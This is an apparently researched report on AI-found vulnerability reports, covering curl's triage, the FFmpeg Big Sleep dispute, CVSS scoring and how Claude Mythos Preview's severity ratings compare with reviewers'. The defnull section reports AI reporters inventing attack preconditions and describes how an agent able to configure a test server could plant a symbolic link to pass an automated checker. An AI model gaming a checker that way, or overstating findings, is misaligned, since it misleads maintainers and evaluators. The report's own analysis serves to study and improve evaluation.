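- **Line breaks in a user's data.** Someone can put line-break characters in a username and confuse the server that receives it. curl regards the freedom to send unusual data as a feature, and leaves it to users to avoid such characters.

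The rule on crashes is especially important for AI agents whose checkers accept any crash. Suppose an agent sets up a hostile server that crashes an unmodified copy of curl by making it read from address zero. Even if the reproducer works every time, through a normal network connection and with data the attacker controls, the finding would probably still count as a bug rather than a vulnerability under curl's policy.

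Crashes are also a poor guide to curl's actual vulnerabilities. The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. Stenberg attributes 14 of them (17.3%) to mistakes that a language with automatic memory protection, such as Rust, would most likely have prevented. AddressSanitizer would probably have missed most of the other 67. To find those, a tool has to test curl against its intended behavior, such as which certificates it should reject.

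The boundary between a low-severity vulnerability and a bug is vague. curl defines a low-severity problem as "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger". The team refuses to issue CVEs for some issues it calls "lower than LOW", because it considers the risk too remote. In June 2026 the organisation that oversees CVE disputes upheld one such refusal. According to Stenberg, each CVE also creates work for security staff around the world, who run checks and updates in response.

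### Public triage and a higher bar

In October the number of reports rose again. About ten a day arrived over one weekend and the days after it, and Stenberg spent most of that week sorting them, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In response, the project asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity findings on its public issue tracker from 26 October. Only high- and critical-severity findings stay private until a fix is ready.

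In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help the overloaded team assess reports and check fixes. He accepted that attackers would also see the minor flaws earlier. He thought reporters were unlikely to post a serious flaw in public by mistake, because they almost never understate severity.

As Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), maintainers first label a possible vulnerability "ASSESS". They later change the label to "LOW", "MEDIUM" or "NONE". "NONE" covers problems with less than low security risk or no risk at all. Anyone can object with a reasoned argument, and the team may reconsider.

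At the same time, the project was raising its standard for what counted as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg complained that AI models put together "crazy sequences or option combinations" that no real application was likely to use. Other reports described failures that happened every time, so a developer would notice them at once. Stenberg could not dismiss all low-severity findings, because a reporter can appeal to the wider CVE programme, which may issue a CVE itself. But he intended to reject more of those that would not hurt any users.

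### The 45 findings of November

A curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November, an automated email listed 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and the other 44 low. Each came with a written report and a reproducer, and many with a suggested fix. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analyzed when Stenberg wrote about the batch.

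The next table gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45, from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), by Stenberg.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The last finding described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. A project that applied such patches automatically would have become less secure.

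The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but the team judged only five of those 41 to be vulnerabilities. A reproducer helps much more with confirming that a problem exists than with deciding whether it is a vulnerability. It can show what curl does when a program sets an unusual combination of options, but not whether any real program uses that combination. Stenberg called the findings "theoretical" because AI tends to report problems that no user has ever run into.

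In this batch, 80% of the reports were just bugs, compared with an average of about 43% across all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. The higher figure does not by itself make OSS Scanner less accurate than other reporters, because a report that is not just a bug may be either a vulnerability or a mistake. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of an April post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15% to 16%. If that rate held for the same period as the 43%, just under 60% of earlier reports had identified a real problem. On that rough estimate, OSS Scanner was much better than the average reporter at finding real faults, but worse at judging which ones mattered for security.

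Nearly all the earlier reports had also involved AI, so the comparison is not between AI and people. One possible reason for the difference is that a person who sends in a single finding has usually decided it is worth sending, while OSS Scanner sent everything it had classed as a vulnerability.

The higher bar makes the 11.1% hard to compare with any earlier figure. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities in the spring, though Stenberg does not say how many. If even four had, the confirmed rate would have been nine out of 45, or 20%. The 91% is more stable, because a finding moved from "low" to "just a bug" is still a real fault.

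Neither side thought these flaws were serious. Anthropic had rated all but one as low severity, so the disagreement was mostly about whether minor faults counted as vulnerabilities. The 36 bugs were therefore not false warnings of a dangerous attack. It would also be misleading to count all 45 as "vulnerabilities found by AI" without saying who judged them to be vulnerabilities.

The maintainers had to spend time on every finding, whatever its importance. In his October slides, Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. A few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs still had no fix on 18 November. Stenberg was glad to have bugs to fix, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

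### Marketing and real findings

Stenberg holds two views of AI bug-hunting that people often treat as opposites. In May he concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, and thought any improvement was too small to matter much. In October he argued against people who wanted projects to ignore AI reports. He wrote that the reports were usually accurate and that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI had found it would leave users exposed.

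The two views are compatible because the first compares Mythos with other AI tools, while the second concerns AI reports in general. Even in the May post, Stenberg wrote that AI tools were significantly better than any traditional code analyzer, and warned that projects that did not use them were giving attackers time to find the flaws first.

The evidence for the second view is stronger. It includes hundreds of reports and dozens of accepted vulnerabilities, whereas the judgement on Mythos came from one scan of code that three other AI tools had already examined. Stenberg said the model might do much better on other projects. The scan also tested only whether the model could find flaws. In *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview's lead over other models was much larger at turning a known bug into a working exploit. The flaw that OSS Scanner found in September is another reason to be cautious about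 the marketing verdict, although it may have come from a different model.

### How far the record applies elsewhere

curl is an unusual test case because so many people and tools have already searched it for flaws. Fuzzers run on it continuously, and outside experts have completed five official audits. The project bans risky functions, and its developers have rewritten the average line of code about four times. The Mythos report itself predicted that the most heavily used parts of curl were unlikely to yield anything, and found nothing there.

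A less tested project would probably have more vulnerabilities, and worse ones. Stenberg expects any project that has never used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws when it starts using them. Most curl findings are low severity partly because so much work has already gone into curl, so their low severity is not evidence that AI finds only minor problems.

The proportion of findings that are just bugs may also differ in other projects, because it depends on what each project counts as a vulnerability. A project that counts every remotely triggered crash as one would confirm a higher share of findings than curl, even if the scanner found the same kinds of fault in both.

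The team's verdicts are also limited because, according to Stenberg, it does not know how others use the library and so rates a flaw only from curl's point of view. When it dismisses an odd combination of options as too unlikely, it is making an informed guess about thousands of applications, most of whose code it has never seen. If one of them does use that combination, its developers may never hear of the problem, because the team issues no CVE for a flaw it classes as an ordinary bug.

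## Disputes between finders and maintainers over single bugs

Most vulnerability reports end in a fix or a rejection without a public argument. When finders and maintainers do argue publicly, each side has to explain what it thinks a reproducer proves. In the disputes below, they mostly agreed about what the code did but disagreed about whether an attacker could exploit it and who should determine this. People wrote about these cases because someone was annoyed, so the cases show how disagreements arise but not how common they are.

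### FFmpeg and Google's Big Sleep

The volunteers who write FFmpeg want it to play every video file ever made, including the animations in old computer games. In March 2025, Lauss proposed improvements to FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a format that the games company LucasArts used in the 1990s (*avcodec/sanm*, 2025). One LucasArts game, *Rebel Assault*, stores some images undecoded and draws them again later, and the new code did the same. Big Sleep, an AI system built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, then found a memory error in this feature.

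Google described the fault in the public catalogue, in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025):

1. A crafted file tells FFmpeg to store an image with an invalid size. The function that handles the image stops early but returns the code for success, so FFmpeg stores the image anyway.
2. The file then tells FFmpeg to draw the stored image at a shifted position. The same function runs again, and this time it sets up new buffers and frees the memory that held the image.
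3. FFmpeg goes on reading the image from the freed memory. Afterwards it writes four bytes there to restore the image's original position.

The write could corrupt a program's records of its own memory. Google rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10, but its entry contains no exploit. In its *CVE-2025-59734*, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, said the main danger was a crash.

FFmpeg accepted the bug, and on 21 August 2025 Niedermayer (2025), in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, submitted a fix that credited Big Sleep and named three crafted animation files that had triggered the error. Ten weeks later, FFmpeg's account on X called the finding "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to repair it, as Rudra (2025) reported in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. The account stressed how obscure the code was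 but did not deny that the memory error existed.

Some press coverage made the bug sound even more obscure than it was. Rudra wrote that the vulnerability affected only the opening frames of *Rebel Assault II*, as did Jacobs in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. FFmpeg's account had posted about a patch for 10 to 20 frames of that game, but that patch was almost certainly a separate feature, which blurs the edge of a visual effect. Lauss added that feature in November, as the project's *Commit graph* (2025) shows, and Niedermayer had already fixed the vulnerability in August.

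The game's age does not limit who is exposed, because people who don't play it can also run the faulty code. According to *Decoders*, part of FFmpeg's documentation, an ordinary build includes every decoder written by FFmpeg's own developers unless someone switches it off. An attacker can also choose which decoder runs. To recognise the format, the code in FFmpeg's *smush.c* ignores the file's name and checks two four-letter codes near the start of the file. If they match, it returns the highest possible score. Google added that the error occurs as soon as FFmpeg probes a file to see whether it is in this format, so nobody has to play the file.

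A website that converts strangers' videos could therefore run this decoder even if nobody there had heard of *Rebel Assault*. A commenter in *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, made the same point at the time. Another commenter, in a second copy of the thread, cited FORCEDENTRY, an attack by the spyware company NSO Group that got into iPhones through a decoder for an old image format. The Smush decoder's obscurity alone would not have protected an application that used FFmpeg, but switching the decoder off would have, and running FFmpeg in a good sandbox would have limited the damage.

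Google had set out its side of the argument in July, when Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced that the team would publish the name of the project and product, the date of the report and the deadline for a fix within about a week of reporting a flaw. Big Sleep would follow the same policy. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the full details become public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if one arrives within the 90. Willis argued that a fix in a library protects nobody until the makers of browsers, phones and other products have shipped it, so those companies need to know early that one is coming. He conceded that the notices could bring unwelcome attention to projects whose code nobody else ships.

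FFmpeg is not such a project, since Chrome, Firefox and VLC all use it. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, also defended publication, arguing that it serves the public even when it temporarily adds to maintainers' work. But the policy sets dates for publication and leaves the repair to the project, so it does not resolve FFmpeg's complaint about labour. That burden also predates the use of AI to find bugs. In January 2012, Niedermayer submitted his first fix for a fault found by Google's fuzzers, and several dozen rounds of fuzzing followed in the next two years, according to Google (2014).

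Neither side seems to have emphasized the most important question, which was whether anyone had installed the faulty code. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734* traces the flaw to a change made during the development of FFmpeg 8.0 and lists fixes made before 8.0 was released. If Debian is right, no numbered release contained the flaw, and it exposed only people who had built FFmpeg from development code dating from between the change and the fixes. Google's entry lists versions from 7.1.1 up to, but not including, 8.0 as affected. Google may have tested a development copy and named the last release before it, but the entry does not explain the range.

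Someone with the three crafted files could settle this by running them through an unmodified copy of version 7.1.1 built with a sanitizer. If FFmpeg misused memory in that test, Google would be right that ordinary users were exposed; otherwise, the maintainers would have a far better argument than the age of the game. The dispute ended without such a test. FFmpeg had a fix, and Google's entry still listed 7.1.1 as affected in February 2026.

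### Reports that assume a break-in

In the FFmpeg case, the attacker needed only to send a file. The attacks described in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* require much more. Besides the forged cookies and the internal text-decoding function, defnull describes a report about a web application that serves files from a public folder. If the folder contains a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to the server's password file, a visitor can read the password file by requesting the link. A test of this would succeed every time, because the application is meant to serve whatever is in the folder.

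The attacker still needs a way to put the link in the folder. Someone who can already create links there has broken into the server by other means, and an administrator who creates one has published the file by mistake. Another report, about a web framework, describes an attack that depends on two mistakes by other people. The framework lets developers add headers, the lines of information that precede a web page. An attacker could insert extra headers if a developer copied a visitor's text into a header without checking it and the server software then passed on characters that web standards forbid.

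defnull gives only the maintainer's side, so the reporters' answers are unknown. They could have had a good one. Some applications unpack archives from strangers, and an archive can contain symbolic links. A reporter who found an application that unpacked such an archive into its public folder would have a real attack, although the fault might lie in the code that did the unpacking. That is roughly the evidence defnull asks for. The reporter should demonstrate the entire attack under realistic circumstances, or show how the starting conditions could arise by accident or through an attacker's efforts.

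defnull also tells maintainers to check their own side. If a report assumes an insecure configuration, the documentation should warn against it and the defaults should be safe. Extra checks for common mistakes do no harm, but leaving them out is not automatically a vulnerability. In the headers case, a framework could reject line breaks cheaply, and adding that check would not require anyone to settle whose fault the attack was.

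The forged cookies are a harder case than they appear in defnull's list. An attacker with a stolen signing key could already forge a cookie and perhaps log in as someone else. Because the server reads the cookies with a Python tool that can run code, the attacker can also take control of the server. defnull makes an exception for actual bugs that drastically increase the damage another common bug can do, and says that developers should fix them, but thinks an ordinary public bug report is usually enough even then. The cookies fall under this exception only if reading them that way is a bug rather than a documented design choice, and a reproducer cannot show which it is.

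A test can fairly assume that an attacker has already broken in if the software is designed to withstand that, as Firefox's sandbox is, but a folder of public files isn't designed to protect against links that its owner puts there.

In defnull's experience, AI invents these conditions most often when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is one maintainer's impression, but automatic checkers could easily encourage the habit. If a checker passes any agent that retrieves the password file through the web application, an agent that can configure the test server could create the link itself, request it and pass. To prevent this, the agent's developers would have to set up the server themselves, using default settings, and give the agent only a visitor's access.

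### curl and the hostname with a leading dot

The reporter in the curl dispute had found a real mistake in security code. When curl opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate that lists the names it covers. A wildcard certificate for \*.example.com covers www.example.com and other names of that form. To check a name against a wildcard, curl finds the first dot in the name and compares everything from there with the part of the wildcard after the asterisk.

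If the name is .example.com, the first dot is also the first character, so the function compares the whole name with ".example.com" and accepts it. This lets the asterisk match an empty string, which the standard does not allow. The finder's summary, copied in Vulners' *curl*, called the fault a certificate hostname validation bypass, which sounds alarming because certificates stop an impostor from posing as a bank.

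curl fixed the function on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it, then went on discussing whether it deserved CVE. In Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026), he lists what an attack would need:

- The user, or a redirect from a malicious server, must send curl to a name that starts with a dot.
- The computer must find an address for that name, although the internet's naming system, DNS, does not permit it. Someone could add it to a file of addresses on the machine, which normally takes administrator rights.
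- The server at that address must hold a wildcard certificate for the same domain.
- The copy of curl must use one of the encryption libraries for which curl does this check itself, such as OpenSSL.

The certificate is perhaps the biggest obstacle, though Stenberg emphasizes it less than the name. An impostor who has a trusted certificate for \*.example.com and its private key can already pose as www.example.com. The bug would add only the ability to pose as a name that hardly anyone uses.

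The finder appealed the refusal to MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue. It was the first appeal against curl since the project began issuing its own CVEs, a period in which it published 57. MITRE first contacted curl on 10 February 2026, asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and received much the same answer each time. On 24 June, MITRE decided that the bug would not get a CVE.

In its letter, MITRE repeats curl's reason, that an attack needs a local attacker with privileges, and mentions no test of its own. That reason goes slightly further than Stenberg's full account. He writes that getting an address for the name "mostly" requires a local attacker, and acknowledges that someone might use such names on an internal network that does not rely on DNS. The ruling is good evidence that curl's reasoning was acceptable under the programme's rules, but weaker evidence that no such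 network exists.

The finder also had a precedent in *CVE-2023-28321*, which curl assigned to another mistake in the same kind of wildcard matching, even though public certificate authorities are not allowed to issue the type of certificate it required. But that flaw affected names that DNS accepts, so a private organisation with its own certificates could have run into it during normal use. The leading-dot bug requires both an unusual certificate holder and a name that is illegal in DNS.

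Stenberg's post does not mention AI, so a person may have found the issue, but the same argument would apply either way. To win the dispute, the finder would have needed to show that, on an ordinary installation, a malicious server could redirect curl to a dotted name and the connection would go through without anyone editing the machine's address file. An example of a real product that resolves such names would also have made curl's position much harder to defend.

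### Who should have to prove what

Both FFmpeg and curl fixed the code without much argument. They resisted treating the bugs as security issues, because that label creates work for other people. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) is an example of that work. Ubuntu's security team had to give a status for FFmpeg in eight releases of its operating system, and it marked six of them "ignored" because the changes would be too intrusive. If Debian's history of the code is right, none of the six ever contained the flaw, yet their users still have an unfixed CVE listed against their systems.

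Jacobs reports that Nick Wellnhofer stepped down as volunteer maintainer of libxml2, a library used in nearly every browser and operating system, citing the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay. A project that loses its maintainer will be slower to fix serious flaws, so many trivial reports can make users less safe even if they are all accurate.

Finders can reply that maintainers do not know how people use their libraries, that attackers combine minor bugs, and that experts have misjudged bugs before, as Ivanti did with the overflow in Connect Secure.

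Finders can take the argument about combining bugs too far. Almost any fault could matter in some imaginable chain, so a finder who relies on a chain should at least name the other links and show that an attacker could obtain them. The Ivanti case is stronger evidence against dismissals, but mainly against those based on how hard a bug is to exploit. Ivanti agreed that outsiders could reach the overflow but judged it too awkward to exploit. Such judgements go out of date when attackers, or the models they use, get more skilful. A dismissal on the grounds that the attacker must already control the server does not depend on anyone's skill, so it is much more likely to last. By the same standard, FFmpeg's argument that a format is obscure is weak, while Debian's finding that no release contained the code would be strong if a test confirmed it.

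AI has also changed what a finder contributes. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, told new members that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment because they contained rare insight, shared in confidence. He withdrew that advice in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026). He argued that anyone can now run a language model that finds flaws about as well as almost any researcher, so the hard part is working out which findings are real. Unless a maintainer already trusts the reporter, he argued, sorting through reports is about as productive as sorting through a model's raw output.

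If Valsorda is right, a demonstration against a real product is worth far more to a maintainer than a plausible description of a flaw, which the maintainer could generate with an AI model. This shifts the burden of proof towards the finder, but maintainers still have a duty to look into reports because attackers have the same models. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, quotes a member of Red Hat's cryptography team who had seen several independent groups report the same AI-found issue while it was still secret. Bachmeyer concluded that projects should treat such flaws as already public and fix them in the open, which is usually quicker.

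A company that took part in the discussion replied that publishing reports puts maintainers under pressure and helps attackers, and suggested using AI to filter the reports. Bachmeyer objected that a filter might throw out a genuine issue, which would then stay unfixed. Duplicate reports can't be used as a filter either. Five reports of the leading-dot bug would show that models find it easily, but an attacker would still need an address for an illegal name to exploit it.

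Some finders now do more of the sorting before they report a bug. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6* (2026) gives the dates for one of its FFmpeg findings. Anthropic entered the finding in its tracker on 26 March and sent it to the maintainers on 28 May, though the dates do not show how much of those nine weeks went on checking. The maintainers acknowledged it on 3 June, and a patch came out on 5 June, eight days after they received the report. Anthropic published the details on 17 August.

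The kind of reproducer also determines how much work is left for maintainers. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6*, a 336-byte video file makes FFmpeg itself read one byte outside a buffer, in three runs out of three, when someone copies the file's subtitles into a particular format. A maintainer can rerun the conversion and then ask how many services do it on strangers' files. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W* reports a potentially worse bug, a write outside a buffer in an audio decoder. But the test fed fuzzer data straight to the decoder, and the published report has no reproducer attached. Before judging the danger, a maintainer would have to find out whether a complete media file can deliver the same data.

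## How severity ratings change between model, reviewer and maintainer

Google rated the FFmpeg flaw 8.7 out of 10 without publishing an exploit, while Red Hat thought the main danger was a crash. People who agree that a flaw is real can still disagree about its severity, which depends on how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. Companies use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, and AI developers use them to describe the flaws their models find. In the spring of 2026, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and rated only 62.4% of them high or critical themselves.

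### How a CVSS score works

Most published scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many databases still use version 3.1. To produce a base score in version 3.1, the rater chooses eight values:

- Attack vector: whether the attacker can strike from anywhere on the internet, must be on a neighbouring network, needs some foothold on the machine (such as a file that a user opens there), or has to touch the device.
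- Attack complexity: low, or high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.
- Privileges required: none, low or high.
- User interaction: whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something, such as click a link.
- Scope: whether the harm can spread from the flawed component to something under separate control.
- Confidentiality, integrity and availability: three separate values (none, low or high) for the attacker's power to read data, change it and disrupt the service.

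Each choice stands for a number. When the scope does not change, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Suppose an attacker can take full control of a server over the internet, with no account, no special conditions and no action by a user. Each of the three high impacts counts as 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical.

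If the attack works only after a user clicks something, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62. Exploitability falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, which is high (7.0 to 8.9). A much weaker flaw might let a crafted file partly disrupt a program when someone opens the file on their computer. Its impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 and its exploitability is 1.83, for a score of 3.3, which is low (below 4.0). The official calculator gives the same three scores.

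The formula also explains why F5 raised its score from 7.5 to 9.8 after learning that attackers could run code. A network attack that only shuts down a service scores 7.5, and changing the confidentiality and integrity impact from "none" to "high" raises the score to 9.8.

### What the base score leaves out

The "exploitability" part of the formula measures how much access and cooperation an attack needs. None of the eight values records whether anyone has a working exploit. In version 3.1, a rater can set attack complexity to high if the attacker must overcome advanced mitigations, but this lowers a 9.8 only to 8.1. In *ExploitGym*, by comparison, switching on standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits. SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI* (2026) reports that NIST gave 9.8 to CVE-2026-2796, the Firefox flaw that Claude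 exploited only with some of the browser's defences removed.

A base score also leaves out how people deploy the software. Under the CVSS specification, raters should assume the software has whatever configuration the attack requires, so a flaw in an option that almost nobody uses can still score 9.8. An organisation can adjust the score for its own systems with separate environmental values, but a public database cannot do this for its readers.

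Some raters do take default settings into account. For example, qs, a JavaScript library that reads the parameters in web requests, failed to enforce a limit on array size, so an attacker might have exhausted a server's memory by sending a huge array. By default, however, qs accepts only 1,000 parameters per request, and every array item uses one. The flaw's description, which IBM reprints in a security bulletin, gives this as the reason for reducing the severity. The lower rating suits most users but could mislead those who have raised the parameter limit.

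Experts can also rate the same flaw differently. In one record in the vulnerability database GCVE, Google gives a flaw a severity score of 4.3 and NIST gives it 7.5. Google thought an attacker had to be on a neighbouring network and could only partly disrupt the service, while NIST thought an attacker could shut it down from anywhere.

NIST regularly compares its CVSS values with those of organisations that issue CVEs. NIST and Apache agreed on 256 of 320 values (80.0%) in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 06/02/2026* (2026). Each CVE has eight values, so they disagreed on an average of 1.6 values per CVE across 40 CVEs. For two security companies, agreement was 98.1% in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 01/08/2026* (2026) and 73.4% in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/10/2026* (2026).

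NIST's stated reasons suggest that it often assumes the worse case when a description lacks detail. Patchstack rated one flaw as having no effect on confidentiality, but NIST changed the rating to high because the description listed "no limiting factors". In another case, from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 03/06/2026* (2026), researchers at Talos rated an attack as complex. NIST's analyst rated it as simple after finding no mention of a race condition, a secret the attacker would need, or a need to intercept traffic. Talos may have known of an obstacle that it did not write down. Because human raters disagree with each other, an AI model would disagree with some of them even if it rated as well as any of them.

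### Mozilla's rule for Firefox

Mozilla rates a Firefox bug as high severity when ordinary browsing can trigger a familiar kind of memory error. Moderate bugs would otherwise be high but require unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Low-severity bugs are annoyances that do users little harm, such as a safe crash. Critical bugs meet the same technical criteria as high ones, but are already public or attackers are known to be using them.

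Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high (66%), 80 moderate (30%) and 11 low (4%). Under Mozilla's rule, a bug that it finds privately and fixes before anyone attacks it cannot be rated critical, so the absence of critical ratings is not evidence of how dangerous the 271 bugs were.

Mozilla says that a high severity rating, which 180 of the bugs received, does not necessarily mean a practical exploit, because an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to compromise Firefox.

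Mozilla doesn't build exploits to refine these ratings, mainly to save time but also to avoid wrongly dismissing a bug that an expert tried and failed to exploit. This makes sense for a team that can fix its own code. The main harm in overrating a bug is that an engineer fixes it sooner than necessary, while an underrated bug could stay open to attack. The ratings are less suited to measuring an AI model's ability to break into computers, because the rule deliberately counts bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable.

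### Reviewers' verdicts in April and May

Anthropic records up to three severity ratings for each flaw that Claude finds. Claude rates the flaw during its first analysis, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). One of several outside security firms may then rate it during triage. The maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and many findings never get one.

The first comparison appeared in April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this level of agreement held for the other findings, the model had found more than a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

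The 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic was sending its highest-severity findings for review first. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called the 89% impressive but incomplete, because it did not show how often the model flagged sound code. A model could rate every genuine flaw correctly and still raise many false alarms.

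The next set of figures partly answered them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had produced 23,019 findings, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202:

- They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid vulnerabilities.
- They rated 1,094 of the valid ones high or critical. That is 62.4% of all the findings they assessed, or 68.9% of the valid ones.
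- They lowered the other 493 valid findings to medium or low.
- They rejected 165 findings as invalid.

Lowered severity ratings outnumbered false alarms by about three to one, so the model was much better at recognising a real flaw than at judging how serious it was.

### From 1,752 findings to 6,202

Anthropic used these results to estimate how many serious vulnerabilities the model had already found. If reviewers would confirm the same share of all 6,202 findings as high or critical, the total would be:

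6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

Anthropic rounds this estimate to "nearly 3,900". Reviewers had confirmed 1,094, and the other 2,779 or so come from the 4,450 findings that nobody outside the company had yet assessed.

The estimate assumes that reviewers would confirm those 4,450 findings at the same rate as the ones already reviewed. Anthropic had been reviewing the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. At half the earlier rate, the total would be about 2,480. The estimate also assumes that few of the remaining findings duplicate each other and that the reviewers' ratings are right.

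The estimate could also be too low, because it excludes the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise such ratings. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred findings from each severity level would give a much more reliable estimate than reviewing thousands more from the top of the list.

### Twenty-seven CVEs with outside ratings

A later comparison by the security company Echo used public severity ratings instead of those from Anthropic's reviewers. It covered 27 of the model's findings that had received CVEs. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* attributes the comparison to Echo's *Mythos Readiness Report*. Echo has a commercial interest in the result because it sells products for securing third-party software, and its report argues that companies need help deciding which flaws to fix.

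Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts. The outside ratings were independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' own ratings.

| Rating | By Mythos Preview | By outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings matched for 13 of the 27 findings. The model had overstated the severity of 13 of the other 14 and understated one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. Only one of its eight critical ratings stayed critical. But many findings dropped only to high, so the number rated high or critical fell less, from 23 to 17.

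Temporal Server runs companies' automated workflows and can keep different groups' workflows apart in separate namespaces. The model found that someone in one namespace could interfere with workflows in another, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, or low. The model had missed that the attacker's namespace would already need a privileged internal credential, and that the attacker could affect only workflows they knew about.

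The other flaw was in MinIO, a file-storage server. The model rated it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. An attacker would need a token with root access to the storage cluster and would gain only the ability to read data. Like the reports that defnull complained about, both findings describe real software behavior, but the attacker must start with a credential that few outsiders could get. If a rater overlooks that credential and sets "privileges required" to "none", the CVSS score comes out too high.

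Anthropic's public records support part of Echo's account. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, all with CVEs, so Echo probably compared the same ones. Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, lists the Temporal flaw as low, as the maintainers did. It lists the jq flaw as medium, but does not identify whose ratings it shows. MinIO does not appear among the dashboard's published CVEs or advisories.

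### Why the agreement figures differ

By November, the dashboard compared Claude's ratings with the outside firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly on 88.0% and were within one level on 97.9%. Both figures are almost the same as April's, although the results from May and from Echo, which came in between, were much worse. The table shows what each comparison measured. Its last row and the percentage for Echo come from the published counts.

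| Comparison | Findings | Who judged | What counts as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports | Contractors | Same level | 89% |
| May | 1,587 valid findings that the model rated high or critical | Firms, and sometimes Anthropic | Still high or critical | 68.9% |
| Echo | 27 findings with CVEs | CVSS scorers and maintainers | Same level | 48% |
| November, all levels | 1,868 findings in the ledger | Firms | Same level | 88.0% |
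| November, high and critical only | 1,430 of the 1,868 | Firms | Still high or critical | 96.0% |

Agreement was lower in May than in April, even though May's test was more lenient in one respect, because a finding downgraded from critical to high still counted as a success. The difference in definitions therefore cannot explain the drop, so the reviewed findings, the reviewers or their instructions must have changed.

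The last row uses the same test as May's but gives 96.0% instead of 68.9%. Much of this difference comes from which findings were included. By May, reviewers had lowered 493 valid findings from high or critical to medium or low. The November comparison contains only 57 such cases, so at least 436 of May's downgrades are missing from it, unless the ratings changed later.

They are probably missing because the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which lists those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first. A finding that a firm downgrades is therefore less likely to reach the ledger, so the comparison favors cases where the firm and the model agreed. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but the comparison includes only 1,868. The 88.0% is accurate for those 1,868 but would be a poor guide to Claude's ratings in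 general.

Even within this favourable group, Claude's critical ratings were unreliable. The firms kept 170 of 302 (56%), lowered 110 to high and lowered the other 22 further. Across all severity levels, they lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised 56. Anthropic says the ratings differ because maintainers often have their own rules for rating flaws, which the firms take into account and Claude doesn't see.

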